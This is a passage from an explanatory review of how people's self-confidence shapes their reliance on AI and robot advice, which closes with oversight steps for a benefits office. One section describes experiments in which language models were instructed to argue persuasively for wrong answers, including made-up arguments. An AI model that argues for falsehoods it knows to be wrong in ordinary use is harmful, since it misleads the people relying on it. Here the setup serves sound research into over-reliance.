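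The experiment could still have missed a real difference. In the 95% confidence interval, the effect of the physical robot's disagreement on the odds of switching ranges from about a quarter to more than three times the effect of the projection's. Holbrook and colleagues also cite mixed results from other research. In one experiment, people were more willing to follow a robot's strange instructions, such as throwing books away, when it was physically present than when it appeared on a screen.

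Their second experiment compared three machines that people saw only on a screen. People switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the animated humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that talked in the same way, and 65.1% with the same box when it gave its opinions in text and did not react to people's choices. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that human-like interaction slightly increases trust. The support for this is weak, because the gap is only about three points and the coefficients for these comparisons have the opposite sign to the percentages. People followed even the plainest machine almost two-thirds of the time, although it had no human form and did not thank them for changing their minds, and this matters more than the small differences between the machines.

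Zonca and colleagues found a clearer difference between a robot and a computer, but it doesn't show that having a robot in the room matters. Participants met the robot, iCub, beforehand and could not see it during the task. Meeting it may have raised their opinion of its abilities, and the computer group had no such introduction. Zonca and colleagues also used data from two earlier studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Robinette, Vollmer, González-Oliveras and their colleagues did not compare their robots with the same advice on a screen.

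These comparisons don't suggest that reviewers are much safer because their system has no body. People's beliefs about a machine's competence seem to matter more. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

### AI assistants that are wrong every time

None of the robots was wrong every time, and the sessions were short, so people had limited opportunity to notice the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop following an assistant that is always wrong. In the first three experiments, 671 American students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular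 answer, although some students in the third experiment only saw the recommended answer.

In the first four conversations, one group had an adviser that always argued for the right answer, and another had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The first two experiments also had a third group, whose adviser was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student's first answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

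| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer the student was very unsure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| An answer the student was very unsure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| The right answer the student was surest of (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The right answer the student was surest of (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

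Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make students less likely to follow the adviser. The difference between 38% and 48% is in the opposite direction, but it is not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, so feedback caused the difference between the two groups. The 48% is remarkable because these students had begun with a right answer and an average confidence of 95%.

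Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, they rated how often the adviser was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 4.0 to the adviser that had been wrong all four times, 4.0 to the one that had been right half the time, and 3.0 to the one that had always been right. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% if it was always right. But in the fifth conversation, the students whose adviser had always been wrong trusted it as much as the other students trusted theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. A benefits reviewer might similarly overrule the system on several files without becoming more careful about the next one.

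Feedback reduced reliance but did not end it. In Experiment 1, students accepted the always-wrong adviser's answers in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Chong and colleagues described the opposite pattern, a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for an AI's failures and rely on it more. The students in Jones and colleagues' study saw the right answer each time, so they had clear evidence that the adviser was at fault. People who learn only that a decision went badly may find it easier to blame themselves.

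### Do less confident people notice later?

Jones and colleagues did not lower anyone's confidence and then count how many errors the adviser made before that person stopped following it. The nearest comparison is between the 61% and the 21% in the table. Both groups had feedback and an adviser that had been wrong four times, but one group was very unsure of its last answer and the other was nearly certain. The figures come from different experiments, and the adviser was right on about half of the last questions in the first but on none in the second. The comparison is also between answers to different kinds of question, not between confident and unconfident people.

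Part of the gap may come from how unstable unsure answers are. Someone with no idea which of two answers is right might choose the other one if asked again, even without advice. From students' confidence ratings, Jones and colleagues estimate that such random switching would produce about 40% agreement with the adviser on the unsure answers and about 3% on the sure ones. The always-wrong adviser therefore did about 21 points better than chance with the unsure answers and 18 points better with the sure ones. By this measure, its remaining influence was about the same in both groups. (The estimate assumes that a student with zero confidence would effectively toss a coin the second time.)

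Confidence mattered more for whether people could tell good advice from bad. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to estimate how often people would adopt a language model's answer at different levels of confidence. They used only conversations where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison.

| First confidence | Adviser right, person wrong | Adviser wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
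| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Unsure people followed true and false advice equally often. Takayanagi and colleagues found similar results with stock predictions. When people were confident, they were more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. But confident people with right answers probably also knew more, so raising someone's confidence would not necessarily make them more selective. Even when people were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers to these deliberately difficult questions were wrong.

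People's general opinion of their expertise did not have the same effect. In the survey after the conversations, they rated their knowledge of physics, logic and probability from none to advanced. Those who gave higher ratings had been more confident and more accurate on their first answers, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more resistant. As in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment on event planning, people's confidence about the particular case predicted how they used advice better than their general rating of their ability did.

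The advisers in these experiments were trying to persuade people and could make up false arguments. Most AI systems that make mistakes don't do this, so the acceptance rates may be higher than they would be with an ordinary workplace system. Students also had no financial incentive to answer correctly. A fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, gave everyone feedback and used advisers that were either always right or right half the time before the last question. Participants ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. They usually recognised the language model as an AI, but its messages were also about four times as long as the human adviser's, so the difference may be due more to the arguments than to trust in AI.

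Arguments can also help people spot errors. Students in Experiment 3 were far less likely to adopt a recommended answer when they saw only the answer than after a conversation. But although they were confident in their first answers, they were no better at telling true recommendations from false ones. In the first four rounds without feedback, they accepted 25% of the true recommendations that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones, compared with 81% and 48% after a conversation. A reviewer who sees only "refuse" on the screen may find it easier to disagree, but she has less information for deciding whether she should.

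## What lowers or raises self-confidence during work with a machine

Most of the experiments so far measured the confidence people already had. But confidence can also rise or fall while people work with a machine, for example because it is faster than they are or because it presents its answers as very certain. Some of these changes have little effect on how much people rely on the machine.

### Believing that the partner is a machine

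People may feel less sure of their own answers just because they think they are working with a machine. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024) showed 14 adults pairs of moving dot patterns and asked which pattern was moving closer to the vertical. Participants said whether they were sure of their answer, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. In some blocks they believed the partner was another person, and in others a machine-learning algorithm. In fact, the researchers had programmed both partners to be right 90% of the time on average.

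Participants were sure of 63% of their first answers when they thought their partner was human and 59% when they thought it was a machine, although their first answers were about equally accurate in both cases. When the partner disagreed, they changed their answer 35% of the time with a supposed human and 54% of the time with a supposed machine.

The drop in confidence explains very little of the extra switching. Participants switched about 49 percentage points more often when they were unsure, so being unsure of another 4% of their answers would raise the switch rate by only about 2 points, but the difference was 19 points. Most of it probably came from a higher opinion of machines. Sanchez and colleagues also concluded that the partner's identity affected confidence and switching separately.

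Participants may have given lower ratings because they already meant to defer to the machine, not because they doubted themselves. Dolan (2025), in *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, quotes Sanchez's speculation that participants assumed the machine was better at the task and lowered their own confidence so that they would rely on it more. Deferring helped them, since the machine and the human partner were both more accurate than they were. Participants' final answers were right 87% of the time with the machine and 82% with the human.

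Some evidence from a task without a machine suggests that confidence itself affects whether people change their minds. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reported in 2020 that altering the evidence people saw made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. People whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69. But the researchers did not control whose confidence rose most, so some other difference between people could explain the correlation.

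### Working beside a faster robot

A machine can affect how people see themselves without giving advice. In *Who's Better?*, Yaar and Erel (2025) asked 66 students to walk around ten cubes and count certain symbols while a robot dog searched the same cubes for different symbols. A hidden researcher controlled the robot so that it finished before, at the same time as, or after the student. The researchers assigned students to these conditions at random, balancing the groups on self-efficacy and other traits.

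Students who finished after the robot reported lower self-esteem than the others. They also counted less accurately than students who had beaten the robot, although this difference only just reached statistical significance. Of the 22 students with the faster robot, 14 said in interviews that it had outperformed them, and eight of those described negative feelings and doubts about their ability.

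The evidence about self-efficacy is weaker because Yaar and Erel inferred self-efficacy from reaction times. Students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Some words suggested incapacity, such as "difficulty" and "problem", and others were neutral, such as "door". Students who had matched or beaten the robot took longer to recognize the words about incapacity than the neutral ones. Those with the faster robot recognized both kinds about equally quickly, which Yaar and Erel take to mean that incapacity was already on their minds. The p-value for this pattern was 0.049, just under the usual threshold. Stress could also have made words like "problem" easier to recognize, and several students said racing the robot had stressed them.

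The study also has no group that worked without a robot. Yaar and Erel suggest that students expected the robot to be better than they were, so even matching it may have raised their opinion of themselves. Some of the gap between groups could therefore come from a gain in confidence among students who matched the robot rather than a loss among those who didn't.

If the effect carries over to office work, a benefits reviewer could lose confidence when she sees the system take a second to finish a file that takes her twenty minutes, though speed is a poor guide to which of them is more accurate. But participants in Yaar and Erel's study did not have to accept or reject the robot's answer, so we can only guess whether such comparisons make people more compliant.

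### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

Many AI systems show a confidence figure with each answer, and people's own confidence seems to move towards it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people in the United States predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%. When working with the AI, they gave their answer and rating before seeing the AI's answer to that question. The AI was right on 80% of the questions, and its displayed confidence also averaged 80%.

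Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d) while people worked with the AI, and it was still 0.30 below its starting value after the AI was removed. Cohen's d doesn't convert directly into percentage points, but judging by how much people varied in the groups that the AI advised, the gap shrank by roughly two points during the collaboration. This change was about the same whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

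The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to learn after each question whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while participants worked with the AI and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32, and the remaining difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant.

Most participants were less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence made them more confident, but they did not become more accurate. Across the experiment, they were right on about 64% of the questions they answered alone, and most were already overconfident. In the opening stage, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17, but this link had practically disappeared by the later stages, after they had worked with the AI.

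All the participants saw the same AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift its confidence caused. People may become more confident as a task becomes familiar, which would also have brought most of them closer to 80%. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's level came down, but a few unusually high averages would probably fall by chance. Showing some participants an AI with an average confidence of 60% would be a better test. If people's confidence does follow the AI's, a system that shows low confidence could make reviewers doubt their own answers, even on files they have read correctly.

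### Feedback about the wrong performance

Feedback helped in Li and colleagues' experiment because it showed people whether their own answers were right. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment with coloured images, participants saw the aid's recommendation before they answered, so the feedback was on decisions they had made with help. They could compare their own impression of each image with the correct answer, but they did not have to commit to that impression first.

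Holland and Neyedli expected self-confidence to change early on, as people learned how good they were at the task, but it stayed flat. Participants rated the statement "I am confident in my abilities to perform the task", which is closer to self-efficacy than to confidence in one answer. Even people whose aid was getting worse, and who learned of each mistake they made, did not lose self-confidence on average. This counts against the self-blame that Chong and colleagues described, although some people may have blamed themselves and others the aid, which might not show in an average.

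The benefits reviewer gets the same sort of feedback when her supervisor returns a file. If she approved a wrong recommendation, the correction doesn't show whether she misread the evidence or read it correctly and then deferred to the machine. Misreading the evidence would be a reason to doubt her ability, but if she deferred despite reading it correctly, she has reason to trust her own reading more.

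### Losing skill and losing belief in it

Someone who lets a machine do a task gets less practice and may become less skilled at it, less confident, or both. Most of the experiments measure only skill.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent tests. In one, people worked on fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant with access to the answers. That group then lost the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had used the AI got 57% of these problems right and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%.

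That comparison exaggerated the difference. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, tested everyone's ability before the AI became available. The gap in correct answers was smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant.

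In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later got 65% right on their own, while those who had mainly asked for hints got 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints protect skill.

On Bandura's account, the extra skipping could be a sign of lower self-efficacy, but Liu and colleagues never asked participants how able they felt. Their explanation is that the AI led people to expect immediate answers. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI.

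Over longer periods, the evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Those who had practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 17% worse than the control group once they no longer had it, while a version that made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers did much less harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in several hospitals, where doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before the hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The same paper cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill.

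Performance with an AI is a poor guide to what someone could do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, researchers predicted people's later unaided results from their results in an earlier phase when AI help was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI. A manager who judged a reviewer's skill by the accuracy of decisions made with the system would make the same mistake.

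Belief in one's ability can also fall, depending on the kind of help. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that as people wrote with a language model, their self-efficacy declined and their trust in the model rose. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a much smaller study, all five people who got AI feedback on their sentences lost self-efficacy between two writing sessions, by 5.7 points on average. Self-efficacy rose by 11.1 points among those who used AI to come up with ideas, and hardly changed among those who used it for everything or not at all. In groups this small, one or two people can change the average a lot. Still, constant correction might be more discouraging than help with ideas, and a system that contradicts a reviewer's decisions is more like the sentence feedback.

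People can also lose a skill without losing confidence in it. Koch describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems with a language model. They scored about three points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Someone who gets good results with a machine's help may not get a chance to find out what she can no longer do on her own.

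### Surer after wrong advice

In five experiments with 3,132 people, access to an AI made participants much more confident and much less accurate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In most of the experiments they could choose whether to ask the AI, but in the last one they saw its answer automatically.

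The table shows results from two of the experiments. In the rows with payment, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
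| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, but it also replaced correct answers that people would have given without it. Payment made people with access to the AI more accurate, probably because they relied on it less. In the experiment where people could choose to request AI advice, they requested it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4 when it was not.

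In that experiment, participants also rated their confidence after each question. Without payment, the average was 30 out of 100 for people working alone and 76 for people with the AI. Some of this gap arises because people working alone said "I don't know" more often and presumably rated those responses low. But even if they had rated all of those responses at zero, their other answers would have averaged only about 36.

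Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard considers what participants could have expected, and they had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Newer models the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. The experiments therefore show how easily an AI's answer can replace a person's own uncertainty, but not that the participants were unreasonable to trust it.

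Advice that is usually right can still make people more certain of wrong answers. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) asked 458 people to classify 100 images, with or without suggestions from an AI that was right on 77% of them. On a four-point scale, the suggestions raised people's certainty by 0.26 when their final answer was wrong but by only 0.11 when it was right. When another group also saw how certain the AI was about each suggestion, their certainty in wrong answers fell below the level of people who got no suggestions, and most of the increase for right answers disappeared. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence mostly became more confident. The two results are compatible if people move towards the level of certainty the AI shows.

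### How final confidence hides self-doubt

A person can be more confident in the final answer than in her own answer because she expects the machine to be right. If a reviewer believes that the system is right on 90% of files and that its mistakes are independent of hers, the earlier formula for disagreements gives how confident she should be after seeing its answer.

| Confidence in her own answer | Confidence in the final answer if the system agrees | Confidence in the final answer if it disagrees and she adopts its answer | Average confidence in the final answer |
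|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% | 90% |

The average is 90% in every row because she always ends up with the system's answer. She would approve the same recommendations if she never opened the files. A reviewer who is guessing and one who is 80% sure of her own reading report the same final confidence, which matches how accurate they believe the system is. If the system is right on only 70% of files, they will still report 90%.

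Asking people about their confidence after they see the advice can reverse the apparent relationship between self-doubt and reliance. A reviewer who is 95% sure of her own answer should keep it when the system disagrees, but her confidence should fall to 68%. A reviewer who is guessing adopts the system's answer and reports 90% confidence. A researcher who measured confidence only at this point would conclude that more confident people are more likely to follow the machine.

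People don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the AI acted as an adviser, people's average confidence was about eight points away from the AI's in their own first answers and three points away in their final answers. But the students who gave way to a physical or projected robot in Holbrook and colleagues' study were no more confident afterwards.

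General questions about ability have the same problem. If someone asks the benefits reviewer how good she is at deciding claims, she may think of the decisions she makes with the system and rate herself highly, even if she would dread doing the job without it. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* defines AI dependency to include reduced confidence when AI is unavailable. Ratings that people give while they still have the AI won't show that doubt.

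### A possible cycle of doubt and reliance

These findings suggest a cycle in which a reviewer who doubts herself follows the system more, gets less practice at judging files, becomes worse at it and doubts herself further. Researchers have tested some of these links much more thoroughly than others.

| Link | Evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt leads to more reliance | Stone and colleagues' less confident blackjack players used more hints; Horowitz and Kahn's low scorers changed more answers | Partly tested, but not by lowering confidence before a machine's advice on each case |
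| Reliance means less practice | Most of Liu and colleagues' participants with the AI said they mainly asked it for answers | Likely when people skip the work, uncertain when they do it first and then defer |
| Less practice weakens skill | Liu and colleagues' randomized experiments; Bastani and colleagues' field experiment | Tested over minutes and a school term, with some null results |
| Weaker skill leads to more doubt | Self-efficacy fell in *Authorship Drift*, but AI use raised confidence in other studies | Mostly conjecture |

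The last link is the weakest because people have to notice that they have got worse. While the system is working well, most of the reviewer's decisions turn out right. Whether she loses confidence may depend on whether she credits these results to herself or to the system. If she credits herself, she could become less able to catch errors without doubting her ability. She might begin to doubt it only when the system breaks down and she has to decide files alone.

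Surveys of students don't settle whether low self-efficacy leads to dependence on AI or the reverse. *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* proposes that low self-efficacy leads to dependence. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* proposes that the convenience of AI first erodes self-efficacy, which then leads to dependence. *Does generative AI dependence foster creativity?* cites studies in which students who depended more on AI had higher self-efficacy. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. If a questionnaire counts lost confidence as a symptom of dependence, dependent students will report lower confidence whatever caused it. The proposed cycle between low confidence and dependence concerns changes in the same person over time, but Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode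 confidence?*, note that simple comparisons of students mix these changes with lasting differences between people.

Even if low self-efficacy makes people rely more on a machine, and the lost practice lowers their self-efficacy further, the decline can level off. Suppose a reviewer's self-efficacy drops by 10 points after a bad morning, and the extra reliance and lost practice eventually lower it by another 3. If each further loss is also 30% of the one before, the total loss approaches 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points. At a fixed ratio, the decline would continue without limit only if each loss were at least as large as the one before. None of the experiments measured the size of these successive losses, because none followed the same people from an initial loss of confidence through months of work with a machine.

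## How to design oversight for reviewers who doubt themselves

An office that depends on human review can act before anyone has measured this cycle. Researchers have tested parts of a suitable review process, mostly in short experiments with students or online volunteers, but apparently never the whole process, so some of the steps below rest on inference. The benefits office could take these six steps in order.

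### 1. Choose reviewers who can do the task alone

A reviewer usually has to know the right answer to catch a wrong one. In the example of 1,000 claims, the reviewer working alone would correctly decide 70 of the 100 claims that the system got wrong, so she is unlikely to catch many more than 70 of its mistakes, however confident she is. The office should test candidates without the system, on closed files whose correct outcome it knows. The test should include plenty of files that the system got wrong, because a candidate who is right on 90% of all files may still make the same mistakes as the system.

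In *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), participants judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right, and could ask for a recommendation from an algorithm they knew to be right 70% of the time. Working alone, they were right on about 95% of the easy displays but only about 53% of the hard ones, barely better than guessing. When they asked for help with a hard display, they agreed with the algorithm at least 83% of the time on average, even when it was wrong. Agreeing was sensible, because the algorithm was right more often than they were, but it meant they were little use as a check on it.

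The office should select reviewers by testing their accuracy, not by how confident they sound, or it will lose people who are good at the work but don't believe they are. The test results also give reviewers who doubt themselves an accurate record to consider after a bad morning.

The office needs a reviewer for the files that the system gets wrong, so experienced staff may be worth assigning to this job even if the system helps them less than it helps others on the remaining files. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, although the results were inconsistent.

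The case for this step comes more from arithmetic than from trials. The main drawback is the time required. At twenty minutes a file, testing a candidate on 100 files takes more than 33 hours, and the office would have to repeat at least part of the test every year or so in case reviewers lose skill while working with the system.

### 2. Record the answer and the confidence before the advice appears

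The reviewer reads the file, enters "grant" or "refuse", and says how likely she is to be right, from 50% to 100%. The software displays its recommendation only after she has done this. Without this record, the office can't tell whether she approved the recommendation on her own judgment or deferred to the software.

Reading the file first probably also helps the reviewer notice things. When Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who saw an AI's plan, those who saw it were more likely to overlook a missing step. It is less certain that committing to an answer makes people better at defending it when they are right. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all their participants answer before seeing advice. They thought that showing the question and advice together would discourage people from engaging with the question and increase over-reliance, but they did not compare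 the two arrangements.

The confidence rating is only useful if it means something. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways of improving such ratings. They asked 241 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, without any AI, and assigned them at random to four groups:

- One group thought of the opposite. Before rating their confidence, they named details that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
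- Another group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, and the coins they had left at the end counted towards a cash bonus.
- A third group first made 20 extra predictions with feedback. They learned the right answer each time and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.
- The control group just made predictions and rated them.

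Thinking of the opposite and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error compared with the control group, but betting did not. All three methods made people's predictions more accurate. The control group was more satisfied that its confidence was appropriate than the two groups whose calibration improved, so reviewers' opinions of their own calibration are a poor guide to whether they need help with it.

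Thinking of the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods, and it may be the wrong choice for a reviewer who doubts herself, because she probably has no trouble thinking of reasons she might be wrong. Asking her what in the file supports her answer might help more, but Ma and colleagues did not test that question or look separately at people who began with too little confidence.

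Recording a first answer is slow because the reviewer has to read every file as if the system didn't exist. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit work where speed matters. A faster version would hide the recommendation only on a random quarter of files and on all files where a mistake would do serious harm. That would be enough for measurement but would not protect the reviewer's judgment on the remaining files.

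### 3. Show reviewers their own accuracy beside the machine's

Reviewers often learn about their performance only from corrections, which can be misleading. Suppose the reviewer in the 1,000-claim example never defers to the system when they disagree. A supervisor who checks only the files on which she overruled the system will tell her she was wrong on 56% of them, although she was right on 88% of all the claims. The three returned files in the benefits office may not have been evidence of poor work.

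A better report would compare a reviewer's first answers with the system's on a random sample of files, by type of case. She might learn that she is right on 85% of claims that depend on psychiatric reports, compared with 72% for the system, but on only 80% of those that depend on income records, compared with 97%. She would then have a reason to keep her own answer on the psychiatric claims and defer to the system on the income claims.

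The experiments on feedback only partly support this idea. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, 117 people predicted incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half had the feedback session first, and they were more accurate than the others both before and after seeing the AI's answer. They also ignored correct advice less often, by the researchers' measure, but followed wrong advice about as often as the others did.

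The measure of how often people ignore correct advice counts every wrong final answer on cases where the AI was right. It therefore falls when people's initial answers improve, even if they respond to advice as before. The feedback group had practised on 20 extra cases and seen the answers, so the session may have worked mainly by training them to predict incomes. When people disagreed with the AI, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they ended up with the right answer.

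Liang and colleagues' participants distinguished between easy and hard cases when deciding whether to ask for advice. In one experiment, 162 students practised either on easy displays only or on both easy and hard ones. Practising on hard displays showed students how badly they did on them but didn't improve their skill. Afterwards, these students asked for the algorithm's recommendation on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for the other students. Both groups asked on only 8% of easy displays. The experiment comes close to testing lowered self-efficacy for one kind of case, but Liang and colleagues did not measure confidence, and the extra practice may have taught students other things about the task.

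Showing people accuracy figures alone had less effect. Summaries of students' own accuracy had no overall effect on how often they asked for help. In the next experiment, all 65 students also saw the algorithm's accuracy, and half read that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using it. Students who read this hint asked for the algorithm's help on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people a rule that was right 70% of the time and warned them that most people couldn't beat it. Most still departed from the rule and did worse, and they did so more often when they got feedback.

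The office should therefore go through some of the sampled files with the reviewer and not just send her a table. It also needs enough files of each type, because if she has done only ten psychiatric claims, one lucky guess changes her score by ten percentage points.

If the system displays its confidence, the office should check that those ratings are well calibrated before reviewers see them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, then showed them answers from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were well calibrated, but by only 2 when they were badly calibrated.

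Those 20 points exaggerate what a real system's confidence scores could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated if a right answer had high confidence or a wrong answer had low confidence. Even a system that is well calibrated in the usual sense gives some wrong answers with high confidence. They therefore compared labels that pointed to the truth with labels that pointed away from it. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the puzzles could explain some of the difference.

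Misleading confidence is still a danger. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people who had received feedback more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence matched the accuracy of its answer, but more when it didn't. Li and colleagues found that people's own confidence tends to move towards the AI's, so a badly calibrated system could also distort the ratings the office collects.

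### 4. Offer a second reader when confidence is low

A reviewer who is only 55% sure needs a better option than guessing or following the system. The office could let her send the file to a colleague, who decides it without seeing her answer or the system's. Suppose two readers are each right on 70% of such files and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on 58% of the files and be right on 84% of those. A senior colleague would decide the remaining 42%.

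A reviewer should give her first answer and rate her confidence in it before she sees the system's recommendation, and low confidence should send the case to a second reader. If only disagreements with the system led to a second reading, she could avoid the delay by agreeing. She might still overstate her confidence to save time, so the office should also send a random sample of confident answers to a second reader. The option to say "I can't decide" should come before the advice too, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped choosing that option once they had access to an AI.

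If reviewers are unsure about 200 files in every 1,000, second readings will take about 67 hours, plus the senior colleague's time. No experiment has tested this arrangement with self-doubting reviewers, so the case for it is inferred from their tendency to defer when unsure.

A second opinion from other AI models would be cheaper. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 72 doctors who had been trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted by the researchers. One group also received a two-part "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgment of three language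 models from different families.

Blinded reviewers scored the nudged doctors' reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. The score measures overall diagnostic reasoning, not the number of errors caught. The doctors got both parts of the nudge together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light also gave them new information about each case, so it may have helped without changing how they saw their own ability. If the models make the same mistake, a green light on a wrong recommendation could make it even harder for an unsure reviewer to object.

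The machine could also withhold advice on some files. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond when an AI does this. Participants rated their financial skill, which is close to self-efficacy, and then made eight decisions about personal finance. The AI advised one group on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. The researchers then compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, where everyone got a recommendation.

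| Perceived expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who thought highly of their skill more willing to accept later advice. Acceptance fell slightly among the others, but the drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the 15-percentage-point increase to a lighter mental burden, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 points of it.

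When the AI always gave advice, people with lower opinions of their skill accepted far more of it. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how sure people were of each answer and whether the answer was good. But the comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that a low opinion of their skill made people accept more advice. Jones and colleagues and Colombatto and colleagues, by contrast, found that general ratings of ability had little to do with how closely people followed advice.

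The advice in this experiment was always sound, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers catch errors. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would probably abstain on difficult files. A self-doubting reviewer would then get no advice on the files that worry her most. If the benefits office uses a system that abstains, it should also send those files to a second reader.

### 5. Make overriding cheap and safe from blame

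If approving a claim takes one click but overriding requires a form, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the claim. Both decisions should take the same number of steps. If the office wants written reasons, it should ask for them on a random sample of approvals as well as overrides.

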